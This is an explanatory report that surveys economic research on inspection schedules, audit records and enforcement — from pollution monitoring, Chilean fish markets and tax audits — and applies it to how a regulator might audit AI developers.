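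In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018) study a regulator that can commit to an inspection schedule. A firm's effort affects the quality of its product, and its profits depend on the public's belief about that quality. Each inspection reveals the true quality. Inspections encourage effort, and the regulator may also value the information they provide, for example because it helps customers choose between firms.

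The best policy in this model divides firms into two lists. The regulator leaves recently inspected firms alone for a fixed time, which may depend on their last result. It then inspects some of them at once and moves the others to a second list, where each firm faces the same chance of inspection however long it has been there. If information from inspections has no value beyond encouraging effort, this break disappears and inspections are purely random. If effort is easy to encourage, fixed dates tend to be best. An inspector mainly worried about developers cheating therefore has less reason to grant a break than one who mainly wants to inform the public.

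Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, also arrive at fixed inspection dates, but for a different reason. Their inspector can't commit to inspecting, so it carries out costly inspections only if skipping them would hurt it. With a fixed cycle, the inspected party notices a missed inspection, concludes that the inspector is no longer vigilant and stops making an effort, whereas with random inspections it can't tell whether a visit was skipped or none was due. The best equilibrium therefore has regular inspections, which stop while the party reports itself out of compliance and pays a fine. The fine is lower if the party reports early, because otherwise it would try to fix the problem quietly before the next visit.

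An inspector that is willing to choose at random among several dates must be equally well off with any of them, including the earliest. Wagner and Knoepfle show that it can therefore always inspect on the earliest date without weakening the other side's reasons to comply. Random inspection benefits only an inspector that can commit to it, and it then costs less than a fixed cycle. As ways to commit, Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or drawing a sample and keeping inspection records that the public can verify. So an inspector that uses a published lottery, as Brazil does, can avoid the fixed dates it would need if it could not commit.

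American rules require an aircraft inspection every twelve months, and the two papers explain this practice differently. Varas and colleagues' model would attribute the fixed interval to the value of knowing an aircraft's condition, whereas Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that a fixed interval may also help the regulator prove that it is vigilant.

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) also assumes that the inspector can't commit, but its model has no fines and no threat of a breakdown over a missed inspection. The inspector decides whether to keep approving support for the other party, such as foreign aid or a supply contract, and inspects only when it is unsure whether the party still deserves that support. It learns the answer from each inspection, so it always waits before the next one.

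What happens after the break depends on the inspection result. A party that passed makes no effort at first, and the inspector's trust in it declines. Once trust is low enough, the inspector starts inspecting at random, with a constant chance of a visit at any time, and the party makes some effort again. If inspection were certain at this stage, the party would work so hard that the inspector would no longer want to inspect. A party that failed loses its support. If the relationship recovers at all, the party works as hard as it can until an inspection on a fixed date, when both sides want to establish that it has improved.

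Achim and Knoepfle predict these breaks for inspectors who can't commit in advance, but don't recommend them. They note that an inspector able to commit would do better, either by inspecting at a constant rate while the inspected party always works or by ending the relationship. They also cite the American workplace safety agency, which specifies at least two years between inspections of the same site. An inspector of AI developers that leaves a company alone after a clean audit may be doing what suits it at the time, but it should expect the company to take less care during the break.

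Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (2023) again assumes that the inspector can commit to an inspection policy in advance. An agent works on a long project and is dismissed if an inspection finds it shirking. Periodic inspections are best when the agent's work mainly brings success sooner, and random inspections are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Most AI safety rules aim to prevent accidents or misuse, which is closer to the case where random inspections are best.

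Whether an AI developer should know when the next audit can come also depends on the rule being checked. Poor protection of a model's weights may last for months and still be there on a known audit date. A decision to skip a safety test may take a day and leave little evidence, so Dresher's game is the better guide for that kind of rule, and it is dangerous if the developer knows of a period when no audit can come. One developer can face both kinds of audit, with a scheduled review of its security and random checks on its testing.

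### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a large natural test of predictable monitoring. To cut the annual cost per site from about $41,000 to $21,000, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles once every six days instead of daily. It publishes each year's monitoring dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

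The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. This gap is small on average, comparable to the average difference between weekdays and weekends, but it exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared where a site's six-day monitor had been retired. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule.

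After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it used to cover. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back because of the monitor rather than moving a fixed amount of pollution to other days. So the schedule secured some extra compliance, but only on one day in six. Local governments seem to have helped, since they face penalties if their county exceeds the limit. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less.

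The satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and observes a whole column of air, so it measures pollution less directly than a monitor on the ground. More recent analyses support the same conclusion. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) summarises a report in which the agency's inspector general found that soot rose by about 4 per cent when some daily monitors went offline and by 9 per cent at sites that measured every third day. But whatever causes an outage may also affect pollution, so Zou's fixed calendar gives stronger evidence.

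### Fish sellers in Chile

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) compared predictable and unpredictable inspections in a randomised experiment with the Chilean fisheries agency. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduces. In September 2015, inspectors visited street markets, fined sellers of illegal hake $200, about two weeks' earnings, and confiscated the fish. Sellers move between markets in fixed groups, and the experiment randomly assigned each of 106 groups to one of three conditions. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekday mornings, and 44 on a schedule that changed from week to week. The other 23 had no visits under the programme.

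Researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake, including fish hidden behind the stall or falsely described as frozen before the ban. The table shows the effect of each schedule on the chance that a stall had any hake for sale, compared with markets with neither inspections nor an information campaign for consumers.

| Inspection schedule | Change in the chance of finding hake | Standard error |
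|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 percentage points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 percentage points | 9.4 |
| High frequency | −7.0 percentage points | 9.5 |
| Low frequency | −16.2 percentage points | 9.0 |

Predictable visits had no detectable effect on sales, while unpredictable ones reduced them substantially, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak varied the days of the visits but not the number per week, so sellers on the unpredictable schedule were not inspected more often. That schedule cost the agency more because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

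The paper also concludes that frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones, which it attributes to sellers learning the inspectors' habits faster. The estimated effect of frequent visits was smaller, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The experiment supports unpredictable visits much more strongly than infrequent ones. It lasted only one month, and about half of the inspected groups were also in areas with the information campaign.

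### When there are too few audits to go round

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's own model includes an exception for an inspector with too few visits to deter sellers in every market. Such an inspector does better in the long run by concentrating its visits on one market, even though sellers learn that the others are safe. Varas and colleagues attribute a similar result to the economist Edward Lazear, who found that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise.

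In the running example, an inspector that announces an audit probability of 0.15 for every period loses 0.775 per developer per period. Suppose it instead commits to an audit probability just above 0.222 in about two-thirds of periods, and announces that it won't audit in the rest. The developer now complies two-thirds of the time, and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 0.37.

Announcing a safe period, in which no audit can come, works only if the developer can't postpone its violations. A fish seller can't sell Tuesday's fresh catch a month later, but an AI company may be able to wait for a safe quarter before it trains a model without the required safeguards. If the company needs to commit only one violation, as in Dresher's game, announcing a safe period removes the deterrent from all the other periods too.

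## Whether to record audits that found nothing and audits that never took place

Even without an announced safe period, a developer that has not been audited for a long time may start to think it is safe. How quickly this happens depends partly on what the inspector records. The inspector could list only the violations that audits found, or list every audit, including those that found nothing. The full list also lets readers see when no audit took place.

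Whether the inspector records audits that found nothing or never took place matters least to a developer that is audited overtly, because it notices the audits anyway. It matters more when audits are covert, and to rival developers with the same inspector, who can learn from one company's records whether that inspector is able to audit at all.

### What readers infer from each entry

In Lukyanov's model, an inspector is either weak or capable. A weak inspector has too little staff or legal access and audits with a fixed low probability q. A capable inspector audits more often, especially when it makes a high effort, but it also sometimes fails to audit. Developers are either reliable and always comply, or opportunistic and comply only when it benefits them.

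Let μ be the probability that the inspector is weak, x the audit probability under a capable inspector, and p = μq + (1 − μ)x the audit probability that the developer expects. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the inspector is weak becomes

μ(1 − q) / (1 − p) after a period without an audit, and

μq / p after an audit.

A clean audit also raises the probability that the developer is reliable from λ to λ / (1 − da), where a is the overall probability of a violation.

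The table applies these formulas to one of Lukyanov's examples, in which a weak inspector audits with probability 0.02 and a capable one with probability 0.8 at high effort. Initially, the inspector is equally likely to be weak or capable, and the developer is reliable with probability 0.1. For this table, capable inspectors always make a high effort, and the overall violation rate is 0.167, as in the running example.

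| What the reader sees | Probability that the inspector is weak | Expected audit probability next period | Probability that the developer is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Full record: no audit | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Full record: clean audit | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Either record: violation found | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0 |
| List of violations: blank | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

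When the list of violations has no entry, beliefs about the chance of an audit barely change. The full record also shows audits that found nothing and audits that never took place, so it raises those beliefs sharply after an audit and lowers them sharply after a missed one. The expected audit probability stays at 0.41 under either record, so the full record helps an inspector that audits and harms one that doesn't.

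If the record lists only violations and the violation rate stays at 0.167, nine blank periods in a row bring the expected audit probability below the deterrence threshold of 0.222. Even a capable inspector at high effort has a 32 per cent chance of nine such periods, because most of its audits find no violation. With a full record, one missed audit brings the expected probability below the threshold, but a single audit in the next period raises it to 0.71.

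### How missed audits lead to violations

The table assumed that capable inspectors make a high effort. Lukyanov asks how many missed audits are enough to make opportunistic developers commit violations regardless of how much effort capable inspectors have made before. In his example, low effort produces an audit with probability 0.2, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.5.

At the start, a developer can expect an audit probability of at most 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.41, reached if a capable inspector tries its hardest. A weak inspector misses an audit with probability 0.98, and a capable one at low effort does so with probability 0.8. Each missed audit therefore multiplies the odds that the inspector is weak by at least 0.98 / 0.8 = 1.225. After seven missed audits, the odds have risen from 1 to at least 4.14, a probability of at least 0.805. The developer can then expect an audit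 probability of at most 0.805 × 0.02 + 0.195 × 0.8 = 0.172.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the future gains that a developer loses if it is caught are worth at most 1 today, so the deterrence threshold is at least 0.185. Since 0.172 is lower, every opportunistic developer violates. The inspector can work this out, so it expects a violation with probability 0.9, and a capable inspector therefore makes a high effort. If the inspector still misses an eighth audit, the highest probability the developer can expect falls to 0.057, because a capable inspector making a high effort would rarely have missed it.

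Lukyanov calls this situation a capacity trap. Extra effort restores deterrence only once it produces an audit.

Developers who draw this conclusion will usually be right. A weak inspector misses violations in seven audits in a row with probability 0.87. The probability is 0.21 for a capable inspector that makes a low effort throughout, and about 1 in 78,000 for one that makes a high effort. An opportunistic developer that mistakes a capable inspector for a weak one usually finds out soon, because the inspector detects its violation in the next period with probability 0.72. The trap therefore lasts much longer when the inspector really is weak.

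A clean audit after the seventh missed audit raises the highest audit probability the developer can expect from 0.17 to 0.73. But it also raises the inspector's estimate of the probability that the developer is reliable from 0.10 to 0.53, which weakens the inspector's reason to audit again. Lukyanov's proof doesn't determine what the inspector and developer do next.

### How far the argument reaches

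In this example, seven missed audits in a row are enough for violations to begin, but such a run may never happen because a finding or a clean audit can interrupt it. The chance of the run is at least 43 per cent, mostly because the inspector may be weak. Violations can also begin earlier, and one missed audit is enough if developers believe that capable inspectors have made a high effort from the start.

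The argument also requires that a capable inspector exerting low effort still audits more often than a weak one. If a capable inspector could choose to audit less than a weak one, a long silence might suggest that it was able but unwilling to audit, and developers would have to consider whether it was about to change its mind. The model also doesn't fit a regulator that fines an AI company and keeps inspecting it, because in the model a finding ends the relationship.

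A more serious limit is that the simple comparison with the deterrence threshold no longer determines what the two sides do when both care a great deal about the future. Lukyanov's second proof works for any discount factor below one, but it requires very long silences. With a slightly lower initial chance that the developer is reliable, the proof requires 575 missed audits at a discount factor of 0.9 and 9,892 at 0.99. These figures are upper limits from a cautious proof and don't predict when developers would start to violate. For a patient AI company facing annual audits, the model explains why silence weakens deterrence but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

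An inspectorate can reduce the damage from missed audits by guaranteeing a minimum level of auditing. Lukyanov compares two systems in which three-quarters of inspectors are weak and the average audit probability at high effort is 0.25. In the first, weak inspectors audit with probability 0.1 and capable ones with probability 0.7. In the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. One missed audit lowers the expected audit probability to 0.16 in the first system but only to 0.24 in the second. The second system's expected probability falls below 0.222 only after four missed audits. Sharing administrative staff might be one way to raise the minimum.

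If weak and capable inspectors audited equally often, the absence of an audit would reveal nothing about an inspector's capacity. When a published lottery chooses which developers to audit, the absence of an audit reveals almost nothing if the developer wasn't selected, because selection is random. If the developer was selected and no audit followed, that is strong evidence that the inspector is weak or unwilling. The record should therefore distinguish between developers that weren't selected and selected developers that weren't audited.

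### Judging developers by their survival

Customers and investors may not even see a list of violations. Suppose they know only that a developer is still operating, which in Lukyanov's model means that no audit has found a violation. The next table uses his example again to show the results for 1,000 developers over one period. In it, all opportunistic developers commit violations and capable inspectors put in high effort.

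| Developer and inspector | At the start | Still operating after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, weak inspector | 50 | 50 |
| Reliable, capable inspector | 50 | 50 |
| Opportunistic, weak inspector | 450 | 442 |
| Opportunistic, capable inspector | 450 | 126 |
| Total | 1,000 | 668 |

Survival is weak evidence of good conduct. Among survivors, the share of reliable developers rises only from 10 to 15 per cent, while the share with weak inspectors rises from 50 to 74 per cent. A surviving developer is reliable with probability 0.28 if its inspector is capable and 0.10 if its inspector is weak.

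Outsiders could also mistake a fall in the rate of violations found for better conduct or weaker enforcement. Audits catch 33 per cent of all developers in the first period but only 15 per cent of the remaining ones in the second. The rate falls because the developers most likely to be caught are gone, while the remaining developers and the inspectors behave as before.

But outsiders would be wrong to assume that violators with weak inspectors will make up a growing share of the industry, because reliable developers never leave and so accumulate too. In another of Lukyanov's examples, the share of surviving violators with weak inspectors rises from 98 to 99.2 per cent in one period, while violators with weak inspectors fall from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent of all surviving developers. Readers of a full record can avoid these errors by separating developers that passed an audit from those that never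 had one.

### When only violations are public

Dilmé and Garrett (2019), in *Residual Deterrence*, give a reason to publish only violations. In their model, an inspector meets a different firm each period, and an audit always detects a violation if there is one. The public learns of an audit only if it leads to a conviction. The inspector wants convictions but pays a cost for each audit, plus a start-up cost if it was idle in the previous period. An example of a start-up cost is the forensics laboratory, experts and equipment that the American Federal Trade Commission needed when it turned to privacy offences by large companies in the late 2000s.

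In this model, a conviction affects later offences only because inspection has start-up costs. Firms learn from a conviction that the inspector was recently active and can continue cheaply, so they offend less for a while. The inspector may stop at this point, but it has a reason to carry on, since it would have to pay the start-up costs again once offending recovered. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it increasingly likely that the inspector has stopped, and offending returns to its usual level.

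A higher start-up cost prolongs the period of deterrence after a conviction but raises the usual level of offending. If inspections are frequent enough, the second effect is larger, so a lower start-up cost reduces offending in the long run. In an earlier version, Dilmé and Garrett (2015) also made stopping costly and found that this could raise or lower long-run offending.

Publishing every audit can discourage an idle inspector from starting again. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the inspector, an audit costs 0.05, starting up costs 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.9. If firms can see that the inspector has been idle, it will start again only if the expected gain from the first audit covers both costs, which requires 35 per cent of firms to offend. The first audit must cover both because the offending rate falls to 5 per cent once firms see the inspector auditing, and that only covers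 the cost of each later audit. If only convictions are public, the inspector can start unnoticed and continue until it catches someone, so a usual offending rate of 11 per cent is enough to make starting worthwhile.

In the running example, all firms gain about 1 from an undetected offence and lose 4 from a conviction, so the inspector is active in about a fifth of periods. The long-run offending rate is about 29 per cent if every audit is public and at most 11 per cent if only convictions are public. Dilmé and Garrett prove that full disclosure increases offending when inspections are frequent enough, but note that it can increase or reduce offending when they are less frequent.

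Secrecy helps in this model largely because the inspector can't commit to an audit rule. An inspector that can run a published lottery has good reason to list clean audits, because developers need to see completed audits to trust the lottery. An inspector that decides each period whether an audit is worth its cost may deter more violations by publishing only those it finds. It can't list clean audits and still hide its inactivity, because readers will notice the periods in which it lists nothing.

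Dilmé and Garrett also consider an inspector that wants to prevent offences and gets no reward for convictions. Its only reason to audit may then be that a conviction deters later offences. But in another equilibrium, nobody expects convictions to deter anyone, so the inspector never audits and every firm offends. An inspector of AI developers that cares only about safety could still fail to deter violations if developers expect its enforcement to lapse after each case.

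### Disclosing what the inspector can do

An inspector could tell developers how many qualified staff it has and which systems it can examine, instead of leaving them to infer its capacity from missed audits. Tan (2023), in *Optimal transparency of monitoring capability*, studies how much of this information to reveal. In the model, a principal privately decides whether to pay for the capability to detect shirking, and an agent then decides whether to work.

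Tan shows that giving the agent a partly informative signal about the principal's decision can be more efficient than telling the agent everything, although the agent then sometimes shirks. A likely reason is that the capability is expensive, and with full disclosure the principal has to pay for it every time because the agent shirks whenever it sees that the capability is missing. A less precise signal may let the principal pay less often and still deter most shirking. This saving would be less attractive to an AI inspector if even one violation could cause great harm.

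Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, also find drawbacks in full disclosure. They study a regulator that decides what to reveal about a monitor with a reputation to protect, while a manager decides how much to manipulate. The monitor has the strongest reputational incentive when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad. The regulator therefore tries to keep the reputation in that range, which it can do by releasing information after random delays or making the information less precise. Verifiable disclosure would remove the reputational incentive.

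These two models concern capability and reputation in general, and they don't justify hiding failed audits from the body that oversees the inspector. That body needs to know about failed audits to judge whether the inspector lacks resources or effort. Giving a weak inspector stricter instructions without more staff or access wouldn't change its audit probability.

### What taxpayers do after an audit

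Tax authorities see the same taxpayers' returns before and after an audit, so their data can show how people react to being audited. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) used random audits by the American Internal Revenue Service between 2006 and 2009. Tax payments rose substantially in the years after an audit, but the effect was short-lived where no third party reported the taxpayer's income. Taxpayers with volatile incomes soon returned to their earlier behaviour, and audits had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers.

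Companies reacted differently. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then became sharply less aggressive. AI developers probably resemble these corporations more than individual taxpayers, since they too have professional advisers and long experience with regulators. But an AI audit may examine conduct that leaves less evidence than a tax return does, so the size and timing of the effect may differ.

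The effect of an audit also depends on its result. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits* reports a lasting increase in declared income after audits, but no increase among taxpayers for whom the authority assessed no additional income. Some of these taxpayers were probably honest already, while others may have learned that an audit could miss their evasion. Lukyanov's model rules out such learning because developers know the detection probability from the start. In practice, a violator that passes an audit may conclude both that the inspector is active and that its audits are easy to pass.

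The depth of the audit affects this second conclusion. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that the Internal Revenue Service carried out more than 80 per cent of its audits in person in the 1990s, but about 85 per cent by post in 2023. An audit costs the agency an average of $6,418 in person and $564 by post. A taxpayer who passes an audit by post has less reason than one who passes in person to think that a thorough audit would find nothing.

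In *Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?*, Lederman (2018) reviews the evidence and concludes that field studies suggest audits are effective deterrents, though some scholars worry that enforcement makes people less willing to pay tax voluntarily. Exceptions include the corporate results for the first years after an audit and some results from laboratory experiments.

### Misjudged risk or correct inference

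*The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments by Guala and Mittone in which participants tended to evade more tax right after an audit. One explanation is that they misjudged the probability of another audit. If a computer selects people independently in each round with a fixed probability, an audit in one round doesn't make an audit in the next any less likely, so anyone who feels safer after an audit is mistaken.

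Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour can be sensible, because some agencies do leave firms alone for a while after an inspection, and a company can notice this. DeBacker and colleagues found that the pattern among corporations was consistent with this kind of learning about audit risk. A company may reduce its taxes more aggressively while another audit is unlikely, then become more careful as one approaches.

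People can also react the opposite way. In the experiment by Alm and colleagues, students who didn't know the audit rate complied more after an audit. They might have learned something useful about the rate or given too much weight to a recent event. Dilmé and Garrett mention a study of the British army in the First World War that found modestly fewer desertions by English soldiers after executions of deserters. There was no evidence that a deserter was more likely to be executed after a recent desertion, so the soldiers may have overestimated the risk.

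Conviction data can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an inspector audits 20 per cent of firms each period and 11 per cent offend, so it convicts 2.2 per cent of all firms. After a conviction, offending falls to 9 per cent. If firms merely overestimate the risk and the inspector still audits 20 per cent, the conviction rate falls to 1.8 per cent. If the inspector has raised its audit rate to 30 per cent, the conviction rate rises to 2.7 per cent. A rise in convictions therefore can't come from misjudgement alone, but a fall fits either explanation.

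Dilmé and Garrett apply this test to a police crackdown on parking violations and street crime in the Georgetown area. Arrests and fines increased greatly over six months, while crime fell modestly. Residents correctly believed that the risk had risen, but they still believed it was higher at least a month after the crackdown ended. Dilmé and Garrett attribute the delay to imperfect information, because nobody could immediately see that the police had stopped.

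An inspector needs to know which explanation applies before it decides what to tell developers. If developers wrongly feel safe after an audit, the inspector can tell them that the probability of another is unchanged. If they feel safe because the inspector does stay away, it has to change its schedule. If they overestimate the risk after an audit, correcting them would remove some deterrence. To find out which explanation applies, the inspector must keep the dates of its clean audits as well as its findings, including those of covert tests. With only six developers and about 1.3 audits per period, collecting enough cases would take many years, so the inspector should start keeping these records with its first audit.

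## What the next inspector should know of a developer's past

An inspector can use dated records of its audits to decide which developer to audit next. Varas and colleagues' policy sorts firms by the date of their last inspection. If the inspector instead sorts them by what past audits found, a violation this year affects a developer's audits for years to come, which can deter the developer from violating the rules even when the fine is small.

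The next inspector needs to be able to read the audit file to learn about the developer's past. But an inspector that knows a developer well may look less carefully, which is a reason to withhold part of the file.

### Two groups with different audit rates

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation for why most firms seemed to comply with American environmental regulations even though inspections were rare and fines were small or absent. In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one lightly and the other strictly. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the strict group, where passing an inspection gives it some chance of moving back.

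In this model, firms in the light group violate rather than comply to stay there, as Friesen (2001) proves in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. A firm that complies in both groups bears the same costs in both, so it loses nothing by being moved to the strict group. A firm that violates under light inspection complies in the strict group so that it can return to the light one.

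Suppose the law caps the fine in the running example at f = 1. A single audit rate would then have to reach 1 / (0.9 × 2) = 0.556 to deter violations. Now let the inspector audit the light group with probability 0.05 and the strict group with probability 0.454, and release a developer from the strict group after one in ten clean audits. The developer's discount factor is 0.9.

Violating in the strict group gains a developer 1 − 1.8 × 0.454 = 0.18 in the current period, so the fine alone doesn't deter it. But a developer caught violating also loses its chance of release to the light group. That chance is 0.045 per period if it complies and 0.005 if it violates, because a violator passes only one audit in ten. Being in the light group is worth about 5 more than being in the strict group, or 4.5 if the move comes a period later. Violating therefore reduces the developer's expected future payoff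 by about 0.04 × 4.5 = 0.18, which is just enough to make compliance worthwhile.

Each developer spends half its time in each group, so it complies in half of all periods. An inspector could get the same result without any records by auditing half the developers at a rate of 0.556 and never auditing the rest. The table compares both schemes and a cheaper version that Friesen proposes.

| Scheme | Audit probability, light group | Audit probability, strict group | Share of periods with compliance | Audits per period, six developers |
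|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for everyone | – | 0.556 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Two fixed groups | 0 | 0.556 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Transfer after a finding (Harrington) | 0.05 | 0.454 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Transfer at random (Friesen) | 0 | 0.341 | 50% | 1.0 |

Friesen's inspector doesn't audit the light group. It moves developers from that group into the strict group by lottery, with probability 0.341 per period in this example, and releases them after their first clean audit. The lottery saves the audits that Harrington's inspector needs to find violators in the light group, and the quicker release gives developers in the strict group a stronger reason to comply. The useful part of the record here is the clean audit that earns a release, because the inspector doesn't need past violations to decide who enters the strict group.

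The savings depend on how much developers care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, Friesen's scheme needs 1.3 audits per period instead of 1.0. Harrington's scheme saves nothing compared with fixed groups if the discount factor is below 0.69. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, likewise finds that firms and regulators can cooperate only if firms care enough about future encounters to give up short-term gains from evasion.

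### When half-compliance is not enough

Neither scheme saves any audits if the inspector wants everyone to comply all the time. Friesen shows that the light group's audit rate would then have to reach the ordinary threshold, here 0.556. Her own scheme already stops working above about 70 per cent compliance in the example, because developers would have to return to the strict group so soon after release that they would have too little reason to earn it. She expects regulators to aim for full compliance where violations are most dangerous, as with toxic substances, and many AI safety rules probably belong in that category.

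An inspector can still use the record to secure full compliance if the strict group is unpleasant even for developers that comply. For example, its members might need approval before each product release. If that burden is equivalent to losing 2 today, it lowers the light group's threshold from 0.556 to 0.278, by the same formula as the lost future gains in Lukyanov's model. Six developers then all comply with 1.7 audits per period, a number that previously secured compliance only half the time. However, a false finding would place the same burden on an innocent developer. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) includes such errors in the two-group model.

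Both schemes also need an inspector that can commit to its audit plan. In the example, developers in the strict group comply, so audits there find nothing. Developers in the light group all violate, and an audit there would leave the inspector 1.5 better off on average. An inspector deciding case by case would therefore audit the light group instead of the strict one.

### What developers have to know

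Developers must know the transfer rule, because the prospect of release makes them comply. In Friesen's scheme, a violation in the strict group is worth 0.39 in the current period. A developer that knows the rule sees that violating would lose it a chance of release worth the same amount, while one that doesn't sees only an audit probability of 0.341 and a small fine, so it violates. A secret rule may still direct audits to the right companies, but it can't reduce the number of audits needed to deter violations.

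These schemes also require each developer to know its group. If a developer thinks it is equally likely to be in either group, its expected audit probability is 0.17, so a violation is worth 0.69. Even if release is worth as much as before, the developer now risks only half of 0.39, because it may not be in the strict group. It therefore violates, and the inspector loses the compliance that the strict group's audits were meant to secure.

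Developers can partly work out which group they are in from overt audits anyway. Under Friesen's scheme, a developer that has just passed an audit knows it is in the light group, but it can't tell when the lottery moves it out again, so the inspector has to notify it. Under Harrington's scheme, a developer caught violating knows it has moved to the strict group, and the inspector has to tell it when it is released.

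With the usual fine of 4, an inspector that can carry out enough audits should do the opposite. Suppose it audits half the developers with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.4. If developers know their group, those in the first group violate. If they don't, each expects an audit with probability 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.222, so all comply. This works only if a developer can't guess its group from its own record, so the inspector can't base the groups on findings that the developers have seen.

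### An inspector that cannot commit to a rule

Past findings can also help an inspector without commitment by showing where violations are likely. New York City used its records this way to find illegally subdivided homes. Before analysts linked the city's databases, inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 per cent of the cases they followed up, compared with over 70 per cent afterwards. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) opens with this example but shows that better predictions need not leave the inspector better off.

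In one model, the risk of violations switches between high and low, and the inspector learns about it only by auditing. A finding proves that the risk is high, while each audit without a finding lowers the inspector's estimate of the risk.

A short-sighted inspector audits only when the expected harm exceeds the cost of the audit. Che and colleagues prove that in the long run such an inspector does no better than one that ignores the developer's record. The record saves money when it shows that the risk is too low to justify an audit. But the inspector's estimate of the risk falls only while it is auditing, and a short-sighted inspector cuts back as soon as another audit would barely be worth its cost. Its estimate therefore never falls far enough for it to gain by stopping. Tips from whistleblowers or victims can change this result, because they let the inspector keep learning when it isn't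 auditing.

A far-sighted inspector also values what it learns from an audit, so it audits somewhat more than the immediate benefit justifies. The inspected parties expect this and violate less. The inspector's wish to keep its records current therefore partly substitutes for a commitment to audit.

This gain disappears if the inspected parties can see the same findings, because they can then work out how high the inspector thinks the risk is and adjust their violations accordingly. An inspector that can commit to a transfer rule should therefore publish it, while one that can't has reason to keep its accumulated findings private.

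Keeping audit records from the inspected party is harder with AI developers than in the model, where each opportunity to violate goes to a different party drawn from a large population. An AI company knows the results of its own overt audits, so the inspector can withhold only covert tests and findings about other companies.

### Laboratory tests of the two-group scheme

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student chose 61 times between complying at a cost and violating. In the light group, a computer inspected students with probability 20 per cent and fined violators 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, the probability was 50 per cent and the fine was 300, so the average fine for a violation was 150. Students who passed an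 inspection in the strict group had either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of moving to the light group.

The table shows how often students in the strict group violated. The model's prediction is in brackets.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of release | 90% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The middle row is the real test of the scheme, because complying there costs more than the average fine. Students given a good chance of release violated less, but the difference was 12 percentage points instead of the predicted 100. The better chance of release also reduced violations significantly in the other two rows, where the model predicted no effect. Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern with a model in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. They found no sign that dislike of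 risk was responsible.

Between 73 and 93 per cent of the light group's choices at these costs were violations, as the theory predicts. An inspector that adopts Harrington's scheme should therefore expect frequent violations among the developers it audits least.

Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, compared Harrington's and Friesen's schemes with random auditing and found a tradeoff between higher compliance and fewer inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections. According to Cason and Gangadharan, students in that experiment complied 12 per cent of the time in the light group and 75 per cent in the strict group. A fixed program did the auditing in both experiments, so neither shows whether a real inspector would keep auditing a group that complies.

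Cason and Gangadharan also describe a 1993 experiment by Alm and others that compared two rules for inspectors who find a violation. Under one, the inspector audited the offender's next two periods, and under the other, earlier periods. Auditing the next periods produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then behave for two periods. Auditing earlier periods requires evidence that lasts, and Cason and Gangadharan doubt that environmental regulators usually have it.

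### Texas plants with the same owner

The Texas environmental regulator uses a published rule of this kind. It gives each plant a score for its own record and each owner a score for the record of all its plants. Worse scores bring more inspections. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants under hazardous waste and water pollution rules from 2012 to 2020. Violations at one plant were correlated with violations at the owner's other plants, and a plant had fewer violations when it was more likely to be inspected.

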